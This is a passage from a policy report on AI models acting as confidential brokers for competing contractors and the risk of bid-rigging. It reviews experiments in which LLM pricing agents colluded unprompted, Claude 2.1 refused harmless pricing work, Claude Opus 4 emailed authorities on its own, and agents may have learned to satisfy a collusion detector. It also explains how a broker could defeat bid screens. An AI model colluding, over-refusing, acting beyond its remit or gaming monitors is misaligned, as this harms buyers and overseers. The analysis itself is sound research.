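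After being told that the points had stopped, the pairs still approved each other's work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the new agent refused at first, but it could pick up the practice if the points continued. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent returned to mutual approval within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for two fresh agents. With the points stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the practice in every case.

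Ignoring a rule that makes the job impossible looks more like taking a shortcut than forming a cartel. Cahyono also tried two market versions, but neither gave a usable result. If the finding applies to brokers, deleting each session would make a broker less likely to resume coordinating its clients. But cartel members who resubmitted their past deals would restore the memory that sustains the coordination.

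### Would a model refuse to fix prices?

In October 2024 Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers or form a cartel. It answered that it would not, and called such conduct illegal and unethical. In their experiment, pricing agents running on an earlier version of GPT-4 had already kept prices high. Nobody had asked those agents to form a cartel, and they had not agreed to anything, so the two results don't conflict. But a firm would have learned little from ChatGPT's answer about how the model sets prices.

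Models can also refuse pricing tasks that involve no collusion. In a preliminary test by Fish and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused in two of three runs to set prices for a firm that had no competitors. One of its explanations was that its advice might manipulate prices.

The vending simulations contain refusals that fit the situation better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the private reasoning behind refusals by two Claude models. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning put ethics and integrity above short-term gains, while Opus 4.8's described raising prices with a competitor as "risky and probably against the rules". Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 did collude in similar tests, so newer Claude models have not become steadily more or less willing to collude.

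A model that refuses to broker a cartel because it fears the consequences might agree in a confidential session that it believes nobody can see. Secrecy had a comparable effect on Bottazzi and Park's agents, which on average revealed more of an invention after reading that they were inside a trusted execution environment. The simulation may also distort the results. Models sometimes suspect that no real people are affected, which can make collusion easier to justify, and sometimes worry that the designers have built in a punishment.

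Developers' usage policies commonly forbid illegal uses, which would include price fixing. But these policies bind the user and don't show what the model will do for a user who ignores them. Instructions to the model can have a large effect, at least in a simple market. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers not to collude, the sellers charged 29% less than the competitive price.

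### From rival sellers to a shared broker

None of these experiments involved a single model that was given several rivals' private costs and asked to advise them all. Most also ran for hundreds of quick rounds with the same costs and customers, whereas the contractors competing for the county's road contract bid occasionally, on jobs of different sizes.

The experiments are better evidence of models' ability to coordinate on request than of their willingness to do so. If Arden, Brook and Carr asked a broker outright to choose the winner and set the losing bids, a current model could almost certainly do it. Models in the chat auction arranged rotations and told other sellers what prices to ask, much as Mr Nishio told the Kumatori builders what to bid. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, GPT-4.1 drafted workable deals from private interviews.

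Whether a model would agree to broker a cartel is much less certain. An open request to rig a bid is easier to recognise as illegal than a gradual rise in prices, so a model might refuse it more often than the market experiments suggest. However, a broker's job is to find terms that all its clients prefer, and a rigged bid would satisfy all three contractors. The county, which would pay the higher price, would not be in the session to object. The contractors also choose the model and could try several until one agreed, so the county would gain little if most models refused.

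The market experiments are more informative about delegated coordination, in which each contractor asks only for better margins. They show that a lawful goal and a ban on communication do not guarantee competitive prices. They may also understate what a shared broker could do, because rival sellers have to guess one another's intentions, and they coordinated less when one of them lacked data on the other. A broker that sees all three contractors' costs and recommends all three bids has neither problem. The contractors would still have to follow its advice, but it could choose a consistent set of bids without signalling or price wars.

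A broker might also coordinate less than the models in the market experiments did. Each of those models had a single firm's profit to maximise, while a broker has three clients whose interests conflict, since only one can win the road contract. It might try to help each of them win. Its instructions could affect whether it coordinates their bids, as they affected bidding in Fish and colleagues' auction. An operator that told its broker to protect margins could get very different bids from one that told it to win work.

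Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give one copy of a model all three contractors' costs, give three other copies one contractor's costs each, and tell every copy to improve its clients' margins. If the shared copy recommended higher winning bids than the separate copies did, the difference would measure how much more the county pays when its bidders use the same broker.

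## How could a broker detect and refuse an unlawful agreement?

An operator that wants to stay within the law must run checks before any proposal leaves the session. The easy checks should come first. Public records can usually show whether the parties compete, and the proposal shows what they would agree to. Only a few sessions then need the harder checks, which assess whether a restriction serves a lawful joint project and how much the broker's answer would reveal.

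### Whether the parties compete

A broker that identifies its clients for sanctions checks already has most of the information it needs to tell which of them compete with each other. Tender records would show that Arden, Brook and Carr bid for the same county roads and that the quarry has never bid for one. Company registers would show which clients have the same owner. US law treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one firm, so they can agree on prices.

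A firm can be a competitor in a market before it has sold anything there. The CMA's guidance on agreements between competitors describes a company that was preparing to enter another's market within a year, then promised to stay out for five years. The CMA treats the company as a potential competitor and the agreement as a restriction of competition. By the same reasoning, a paving firm that has just rented a depot near Arden is Arden's competitor, even if the two have never bid for the same job.

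Firms that sell different things may still compete for workers. Arden and the quarry both employ lorry drivers. If their supply contract said that neither would hire the other's drivers, or that both would pay drivers the same wage, that clause would be an agreement between competitors. The broker therefore has to check separately, for each term of the deal, which parties are competitors.

### What each term restricts

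The broker should stop when competitors propose any term that settles prices, bids, customers, territories, output or wages. It has to judge the term by its effect, because few firms would call their plan a cartel. For example, Arden might propose to "focus on" the north while Brook focuses on the coast, and explain that both would save on travel.

The CMA considers a similar case in which two companies make the same two products, and each agrees to make only the one in which it is stronger. They expect lower costs and better quality. The CMA says that the agreement has the object of restricting competition, and that either company could specialise without the other's promise.

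A broker could apply the same reasoning to Arden's proposal. If working only in the north saves money, Arden can stop bidding on the coast without asking anyone. It needs Brook's promise only to keep Brook out of the north.

This check would miss delegated and unwitting coordination, in which each contractor asks only for better margins. The broker can make both harder by keeping its clients' data apart. Donoho (2025), in *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance*, advises designers not to let pricing software use clients' shared non-public data to recommend a price to any one of them. A broker can't follow that advice in every session, because its purpose is to combine private information. But when its clients compete, it can give each one a separate copy of the model that never sees the others' submissions. The copies might still drift towards high prices,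 as rival pricing agents did in experiments, but none could compare all the clients' costs to choose a winner.

### A joint bid and a rigged one

Competitors may sometimes agree on a price as part of a project that none of them could carry out alone. Suppose the county wants a bypass that will take 12 paving crews all summer. Arden has seven crews and Brook has six. Two large national firms will probably bid too.

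The EU's guidelines call a joint bid of this kind a bidding consortium. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that a consortium does not restrict competition if it lets the firms take on a project they could not do alone. Firms that rig an auction usually hide their coordination instead of bidding jointly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU's New HBER and Horizontal Guidelines*.

| | Joint bid for the bypass | Rigged bids for the road repair |
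|---|---|---|
| Could each firm do the job alone? | No | Yes |
| What the county receives | One bid naming both firms | Three bids that look independent |
| What the firms contribute | Crews and equipment | Promises to lose |
| Number of real competitors | Three instead of two | One instead of three |
| What the firms need to know | Costs and crews for this job | Who will win, and whose turn is next |

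The EFTA Court, which interprets similar competition rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, held that submitting a joint bid openly may suggest innocent intentions but does not by itself make the bid lawful, as Mondaq's *Bidding Consortia and Antitrust* reports. Legality also depends on whether the firms were actual or potential competitors for the contract.

The broker therefore has to find out what each firm could do alone. The firms have to make the same realistic assessment themselves, according to CMS's *The New EU Rules on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*. Counting crews is not enough, because Arden might be able to hire five more or use a subcontractor. The broker should ask about both, and request payroll records and equipment lists in case the firms understate what they have.

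The broker should also check whether the group is larger than the job requires. Arden and Brook have 13 crews between them, which is enough for the bypass. If Carr joined with its five, the group would have crews it didn't need, and Carr would no longer be available to help either national firm with a rival bid.

Firms that could bid separately are sometimes allowed to bid together. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of two suppliers of plasma-based medicines that could each compete for a series of hospital contracts. Both had bid separately for one contract and lost, partly because each offered too few optional products. Together they could offer a wider range at a better price, and at least two other suppliers could bid. The Commission concludes that the joint bid restricts competition but appears to qualify for an exemption. A broker should probably send such a case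 to a lawyer, because the answer depends on a forecast of how good the joint offer would be.

A broker can do harm by being too cautious or not cautious enough. Giosa's *Bidding consortia* notes that consortia can be very beneficial to public buyers but can also serve as devices for rigging bids. Guidance from Build UK, a construction trade body, says that firms may not communicate with a competitor about a tender at all, even in good faith. A broker that applied this rule literally would refuse the bypass bid, and the county would lose a bidder. The Latvian Competition Council's guidelines for firms that want to bid together would give a designer a better starting point.

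US law offers less guidance. In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included what the law firm Pillsbury describes as "antitrust safety zones". One zone generally covered collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

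An operator could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Several antitrust experts recommended such letters in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which asked whether AI companies should be free to slow development together for safety. One of them warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that a 1978 Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit. So if Arden and Brook say a price agreement will make the roads safer, a cautious broker should not treat that as a reason to approve it.

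### What the answer gives away

Arden and Brook need some information about each other's costs to agree on a price for the bypass, but they don't need it for the county's smaller contracts, on which they still compete. The European Commission's guidelines allow firms in a lawful joint project to exchange information if the exchange is objectively necessary for the project and proportionate to its aims. The broker can enforce this by limiting what leaves the session, using methods firms already rely on.

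One safeguard is aggregation. The European Commission suggests that firms give their figures to a trustee, who returns only combined data that nobody can trace to a single firm. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that in joint purchasing, the purchasing organisation can do this.

Averaging gives small groups little protection. If the broker told the three contractors that repairing the county's road would cost them $4.27 million on average, Arden could subtract its own $4.0 million from the total and learn that the other two averaged $4.4 million. Repeated questions can also expose a single firm. Suppose five contractors average $4.4 million, and the other four average $4.375 million without Carr. The totals are $22 million and $17.5 million, so Carr's cost must be $4.5 million. Donoho cites a US case about turkey producers in which the court let claims proceed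 partly because the producers could allegedly work out whose figures were whose in supposedly anonymous reports. A broker that publishes averages must keep track of its earlier answers, or at least refuse to recalculate an average for a slightly different group.

The broker can also wait until the data are old before sharing them. Last year's costs are less useful than this week's for predicting what Brook will bid on Monday. Under US guidance for health care providers that applied until 2023, the agencies would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. The three contractors are too few to meet that test. Sharing old data can also still help an existing cartel, because members can use past sales to find out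 who cheated. According to the Commission's guidelines, both present and past data can serve this purpose.

Two competitors that plan to merge want to estimate their savings, but they must keep competing until the deal closes. So they give their sensitive data to a clean team, a small group of outside advisers or employees who don't set prices or deal with customers. The team passes on only its conclusions. If the merger fails, team members may have to stay out of sales and pricing jobs for a while. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for taking control of a Portuguese company too early. Part of the case was that Altice had received detailed commercial information without proper safeguards.

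An AI broker could do much of a clean team's work and, unlike people, can delete what it has learned. For the bypass, it could calculate a joint price from both firms' costs, then tell each firm only the total bid and its own share. Arden could work out Brook's share by subtracting its own from the total, but it would not learn Brook's costs.

### Whether a written ban is enough

Two experiments suggest that telling the model not to help competitors collude would be an unreliable substitute for these checks, although both tested agents running rival firms rather than a broker.

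*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) reports simulations of two competing firms, each run by a language model. Each firm made two products and chose how much of each to produce, and higher output lowered prices. Earlier research had found that models in this kind of market tend to take one product each. The researchers scored this division from 0 to 4, based on how far it exceeded what competitors would do. They ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules.

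In one set, the models received no rules about competition. In a second, they received a notice that prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and said their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a separate program monitored the market and punished suspicious patterns, first with a warning, then by taking 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round. It could finally suspend the firm. A firm that behaved well for two rounds could start to earn relief from these penalties.

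| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, though its effect varied by model. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

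The enforced rules worked much better, but the table probably overstates their effect. The program punished firms for specialising and told them to diversify, and the score measured largely the same behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to satisfy the detector. Profit fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for part of that. The threat of punishment was rarely enough by itself, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

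In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies in the two-seller market designed by Fish and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as both sellers. The first warned the sellers in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second secretly reduced the profits they saw, by an amount that grew the longer they overcharged. The last added a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level. The index below is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

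| | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1.73 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalties | $1.51 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

These results come from the instructions that had produced the higher prices. Under the other instructions, the sellers charged slightly less than the competitive price even without a remedy. The numbers are rough because they come from only seven runs of one model. The third seller also took customers from the other two, which lowers the competitive price to about $1.38 whether or not anyone is colluding, but the two sellers charged even less than that.

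The warning more than halved the overcharge in Garra's market, while the ban in *Institutional AI* barely worked. The experiments used different markets, models and wording, so an operator would have to test its own model. In both experiments, remedies that changed the sellers' profits or their competition worked better than the warning or the ban alone.

An operator could use a separate program that inspects every proposal and can block it, even if the model has approved it. This is the closest equivalent to adding a fourth contractor to the county's auction, which an operator can't do, or fining profits, since a broker has none of its own. Nobody appears to have tested such a program on a broker.

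Blocking is also more promising than punishing the clients. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance of triggering a penalty, S is the penalty, and Δπ is the gain from colluding. The three contractors would gain about $600,000 from rigging the road contract. If the broker has a one-in-four chance of catching them, the penalty must cost them at least $2.4 million. Losing access to a broker is unlikely to cost that much.

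The separate program could also look for patterns across many sessions. Donoho describes a statistical analysis in the RealPage case, in which rents appeared to follow the supply of flats less closely after the alleged conspiracy began. Donoho suggests that designers build similar tests into their software. A broker's operator could check whether recommended bids had stopped following the contractors' costs, but it would have to keep some figures after each session.

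### One million sessions

Even a good check would raise many false alarms, because most users are honest. Suppose a broker handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are unlawful, and its check catches 95% of the unlawful sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The check would catch 950 unlawful sessions and miss 50. It would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful sessions, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 alarms would be correct.

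A broker would raise far fewer false alarms if it first ran a simple check on whether the parties are competitors and whether their agreement has a term on prices, bids, customers, territories, output or wages. Suppose that only 20,000 of the sessions meet both conditions, and that these include all 1,000 unlawful ones. If the broker runs the detailed check only on those 20,000, it still finds 950 of the unlawful ones but raises just 190 false alarms, so 83% of its alarms are correct. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, because a lawful joint bid looks much more like a cartel than an order for crushed stone does. If the detailed check wrongly flagged 10% of the group's lawful sessions, a third of its alarms would be correct.

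The accuracy the check needs depends on what the operator does with an alarm. The mildest response is to refuse to propose a deal. In the million sessions, 9,990 honest negotiations would then fail. Some useful deals would be lost, but the parties could still negotiate through their lawyers.

Offering a lawyer's review would let many of those deals go ahead. At $500 a review, checking all 10,940 alarms would cost about $5.5 million, or $5.47 for each of the million sessions. If the lawyers recognised 90% of the real cartels and mistook 5% of the honest clients for cartels, 855 true cases and about 500 false ones would remain. The lawyer would have to see part of the session, so the broker should ask for the clients' consent first. Honest clients have a reason to agree, but cartel members would probably withdraw.

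The operator could also keep an encrypted record of each flagged session and delete the rest. It might give the key to an independent trustee, who could use it only under a court order. About 91% of the records would concern honest firms, but those firms would suffer little harm unless someone stole or misused the key. The operator would have to disclose in advance that it keeps these records, because it could no longer promise to delete everything.

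Reporting every alarm to an authority would do the most damage. CMS's *Bid rigging in procurement procedures* says that plausible indications of collusion are enough to exclude a bidder from a contract under EU procurement rules, so an innocent contractor could lose public work because of a false report. For even half of the reports to be correct in the million-session example, the check would have to flag fewer than one lawful session in a thousand.

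### Refusing without leaking

A refusal can disclose a secret. Suppose Arden asks for a joint bid with Brook but is unsure whether Brook could do the job alone. If the broker refuses only when Brook could do it alone, Arden can infer from a refusal that Brook has the capacity and may become a rival bidder.

The broker can hide some of this by sending the same message, "no proposal", whenever a session ends without a deal. If 40% of lawful talks fail for ordinary reasons, Arden's estimate that Brook could work alone rises from 50% to about 71% instead of 100%:

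0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

An honest client can't correct a mistake if the broker refuses without explanation. The broker can safely give a reason that rests on public facts or on the client's own submission. It could tell Arden that the tender forbids joint bids, or that Arden's own records show it has enough crews for the job. It should not mention what Brook submitted. It should also limit how often a client can change a request and try again, because the pattern of refusals could gradually reveal the rival's capacity.

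If a rival is already using the broker for the same tender, the broker should not refuse Brook for that reason, because the refusal would reveal that the rival intends to bid. The broker can serve both by using separate copies of the model.

When only one party asks for a cartel, the broker should give its reason for ending the session only to that party and tell the others that it has no proposal. For example, if Arden proposes taking turns winning contracts and the broker explains this to all three contractors, Brook and Carr will learn that Arden is willing to collude. The broker will then have passed on Arden's invitation.

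### Should a broker report its users?

The argument for having the broker report unlawful agreements is that it could be the only party that sees the whole scheme. Intermediaries in other fields already have this duty. US banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions and may not tell the customer they have done so.

Cartel members might also confess first if they feared that the broker would report them. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has urged companies to seek a leniency marker before they finish investigating possible misconduct. A marker holds a company's place in the queue for leniency. If Arden thought that the broker might go to the authorities, it would have another reason to confess before Brook does.

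However, a cartel that knew about the reporting rule would choose another broker. If 90% of the unlawful sessions in the million-session example moved elsewhere, the check would catch 95 of the remaining 100 and still raise 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. The rule would keep most cartels off that broker, but the reports would be of almost no use to the authority.

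Honest firms might leave too, or tell the broker less. A contractor that isn't sure whether a joint bid is lawful should be able to describe it frankly and get an answer. Lawyers keep their clients' secrets partly for this reason. A dishonest firm could also stage an incriminating session in a competitor's name, so the broker would need strong proof of identity before it accused anyone.

An operator that publishes a reporting rule and has a person examine each case is much easier to hold to account than a model that decides on its own to report. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed authorities or journalists about apparent wrongdoing when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. A model that does this may be wrong about the facts, and nobody has reviewed its evidence.

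The arguments against automatic reporting are stronger, at least until someone has measured how often the checks are wrong. A better rule would be for the broker to refuse the agreement and offer a review, with a person considering a report only when competitors have explicitly asked for a cartel. US law does not generally require a company to report a crime it learns about, but actively concealing one can be an offence. If a reviewer finds an explicit request to rig bids, the operator should therefore not delete the session.

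### Getting around the checks

The clients supply most of the facts, so they can try to mislead the broker. Arden and Brook might present a price agreement as a joint project, or hide some of their crews. They could also split a deal among several brokers, each of which would see only a part that looked lawful. If brokers applied different checks, a cartel could look for the broker with the weakest ones.

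The broker could guard against disguised purposes by making the parties sign a short statement of what the project is for, why they need each other and what each will contribute. Mills & Reeve already recommend setting out the purpose of a joint bid in a written agreement. The statement would be kept after the session is deleted, and a false one could later become evidence. The broker could also send it to the county with the bid. An honest consortium would lose little, since its bid names both firms, and the county may know better than the broker whether Arden really has only seven crews.

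An unlawful deal is harder to stop when it is split among several brokers. Brokers could compare lists of which competitors had dealt with each other and look more closely at firms that appeared repeatedly. But the lists would reveal relationships that honest clients had paid to keep secret, and a cartel could still put one part of its deal through a broker that did not share its list.

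## What can authorities do about brokers that do not refuse?

A careful operator's checks protect the county only if Arden, Brook and Carr use that operator's broker. They can switch to a broker with looser rules, or build their own by downloading an open model, telling it to choose a winner for each contract, and running it in a rented trusted execution environment (TEE). Authorities can regulate the operators they know about, but if a broker is hidden, they have to find the cartel some other way.

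The main precedent for regulating a shared intermediary is the case against RealPage, the Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords.

### What RealPage's software did

RealPage sells three pricing programs. Two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, took data directly from the systems that landlords use to run their buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and forecasts of how full each building would be. The third program used figures that landlords typed in, which sometimes included confidential data about rivals.

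RealPage trained models on competitors' data to predict, for example, how likely a tenant was to renew. It used competitors' data again at run time, when its software worked out a rent for a particular building. A landlord received a price that reflected its rivals' leases, much as a client of a confidential broker would. Unlike the operator of a confidential broker, RealPage could read all the data.

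The department also objected to rules in the software that tended to push rents up. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents, and its recommendations could rise above the ceiling but not fall below the floor. Another rule raised the recommended rent once enough flats of one type were occupied. Landlords could set the software to accept its recommendations automatically, and RealPage allegedly made rejecting them slow and difficult. Competing landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings for the software's users.

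### The federal case

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had illegally shared confidential information through RealPage and agreed to align their prices by using its software. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that a competitor without the same store of confidential data could not compete.

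RealPage and the department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025, before any trial:

| Practice | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Using rivals' confidential data to recommend a rent | RealPage must stop, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on confidential data | The data must be at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Building local models from confidential data | Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all |
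| Letting rents pass the ceiling but not the floor | The limits must be equally flexible in both directions, and the landlord sets them |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord must choose its own settings, and RealPage may not reward acceptance |
| Discussing prices at user meetings | RealPage may not host talks about pricing strategies, or about trends based on confidential data |

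One exception covers new buildings. If neither the building nor the owner's other properties have two years of suitable records, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only if that building is in a different metropolitan area.

A monitor paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department can extend this by up to 18 months. It can also inspect the software's code. The settlement's terms last seven years, though the department can end them after four. RealPage paid the federal government no penalty, and under the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) it admitted nothing. Its lawyer denied wrongdoing and presented the deal as approval of changes the company had already made, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025).

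After reading eight public comments, the Justice Department stood by its settlement with RealPage (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The judge had to decide only whether the settlement was in the public interest, so the approval is not a finding that RealPage broke the law. Courts also give the department wide discretion over what is in the public interest.

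Illinois and eight other states are still suing. RealPage argued that the federal deal had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. But the court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's 2 October announcement, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The landlords LivCor and Greystar have each settled with a group of states for $7 million, and WSOC-TV reports that Greystar also agreed not to set rents with RealPage. The Justice Department has proposed settlements with two more landlords, Willow Bridge, in a case described in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), and Pinnacle, described in a September filing. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in the District of Columbia's separate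 case cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). No court has decided after a trial whether the software broke antitrust law.

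### Would the settlement stop coordination?

The American Antitrust Institute (2026) doubts that it will. The settlement lets RealPage use data that a landlord has gathered about rivals and entered. In a town with a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' plans and enter them all. RealPage must tell landlords that it does not want such data, and it must not pass the data on to other landlords. These rules narrow the gap but may not close it.

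The Institute also found an ambiguity in the run-time ban, which covers data from "unaffiliated" properties. The term could cover every building that has a different owner from the building being priced, or only buildings whose owners don't use the software. The second reading would let RealPage keep using all its clients' data to advise each of them. The Institute thinks the first reading is probably right. The department's explanation supports it, since it says that recommendations will rest solely on a landlord's own confidential data and on public data.

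Another objection is that landlords can coordinate without sharing any data. If RealPage told every landlord in a city to raise rents by 20%, each could raise them by 10% and expect the others to do something similar. This seems less likely to work for long, because a landlord that kept its rents down could still take tenants from the rest, and RealPage may not require landlords to follow its recommendations or reward them for it. Harrington and Ortner's model also suggests that a developer selling software to independent firms has little reason to raise their average price. A broker hired by a cartel to raise prices would have a strong reason to do so.

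The run-time ban is the part that matters for an AI broker, because a broker receives its clients' secrets during the session and uses them immediately. The ban would stop it from using one contractor's costs to advise another. The rule on old training data would hardly affect it, because a general-purpose model can give such advice without having trained on any contractor's records. But a monitor can supervise only a company that the authorities have found.

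### How much did rents rise?

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of some 4.2 million flats, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month for each flat priced with an algorithm, or $3.8 billion in 2023. On a monthly rent of $1,800, these are increases of 1.4% and 3.9%.

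Pricing software can also raise rents without any coordination, by recognising strong demand sooner than a manager would. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns. To separate the two effects, they compared actual rents with an economic model's predictions for landlords that competed and for landlords that maximised their joint profit. The predictions for coordination fitted better, but this result depends on the model's assumptions about how renters choose between flats. The Council built on this research, so its higher figure is not independent confirmation.

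RealPage says its use of anonymised data led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. Landlords also often charge a different rent from the one recommended, which could mean the software has little influence. The American Antitrust Institute replies that a recommendation can raise the rent even when the landlord rejects it, so the gap between the recommended and actual rents is more informative than the acceptance rate.

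The evidence favours some increase, probably a small percentage of rent. Across millions of flats, even the lower estimate puts one year's extra cost at more than three times the renters' $360 million.

### Laws aimed at the software

A lawsuit like the one against RealPage takes years, and the plaintiff has to prove an agreement. New York and California have passed laws meant to make such cases easier.

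New York amended its antitrust law in October 2025 and became the first state to ban the use of pricing algorithms to set residential rents, according to Multifamily Dive. A landlord may not set rents on the recommendation of software with a "coordinating function". Software has that function if it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The definition is not limited to confidential data. A landlord can break the rule without making an agreement with a rival, so the state would not have to prove one. A separate provision covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps landlords agree not to compete.

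RealPage sued in November 2025, before the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). In its *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025), RealPage asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* reports that Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the rule on landlords on 29 September 2026. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than other speech. The state therefore had to show only a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose, but she concluded that it would probably fail. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software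 Law* reports that she thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. The state has asked her to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request. The decision does not affect the rest of the law.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which adds little because such agreements were already illegal. It also bans using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt its price, even if there is no agreement between rivals. The law also helps plaintiffs at the start of a case, because their complaint no longer has to include facts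 that tend to rule out independent decisions. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

Devlin thinks the New York ruling most threatens laws that restrict pricing recommendations. California's law should be safer because it targets agreements and coercion rather than advice.

Neither law would solve the county's hardest case. New York's law covers only housing. California's would make it easier for the county to get a claim of delegated coordination past a judge's first review, but the county would still have trouble winning if no contractor knew that the broker linked their bids and nobody coerced them.

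A legislature could close this gap by forbidding operators to use one competitor's confidential data to recommend another's price, regardless of what the competitors knew. This would turn the RealPage settlement's run-time ban into a general rule. The rule would probably fare better than New York's law in a free-speech challenge because it would not restrict the use of public data. It would need an exception for lawful joint projects, or Arden and Brook could not use a broker to price their joint bid for the bypass.

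### Finding the cartel in the bids

Even a cartel with a hidden broker has to submit bids, and a public buyer can test them for signs of collusion. Economists call such a test a screen. One of the simplest measures how widely the bids are spread:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / average

Suppose three competing contractors bid $4.29 million, $4.40 million and $4.60 million. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 3.5%. If they rig the auction and bid $4.90 million, $4.95 million and $5.00 million, it falls to 1.0%. Rigged bids often bunch together because the designated losers only have to bid slightly more than the winner. One auction is very little evidence, but years of tightly bunched bids would be suspicious.

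Screens have helped find real cartels. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues studied a ring that sold frozen perch to the US military. When the ring collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. The Swiss competition authority used a screen on road-building contracts, investigated a suspicious group of firms, and in 2016 fined eight companies about 5 million francs.

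Like the Japanese firms that learned to pass a statistical test, a broker could defeat this one by choosing losing bids with a more natural spread. A high winning bid is harder to disguise. If the county's engineers think competition would produce a winning bid of about $4.3 million, repeated wins at $4.9 million are 14% above that estimate. The broker can make the winning bid look normal only by lowering it, which also reduces what the county pays.

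High bids can also come from a shortage of crews or from lawful tacit collusion, however, so investigators still need evidence of an agreement.

### Getting someone to confess

That evidence usually comes from people. In the United States, the first cartel member to confess can avoid prosecution under the leniency programme, and so can its employees if they cooperate. A first confessor that also helps the victims pays them only their actual losses, while the other members may owe three times as much. The programme works because each member fears that another will confess first.

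A broker can reduce that fear by keeping its clients ignorant of one another. Suppose Arden will earn another $400,000 from the ring if nobody exposes it, but will lose $3 million if someone else does. Confessing earns it nothing and costs it nothing. If q is the chance that someone else exposes the ring, Arden does better by confessing when

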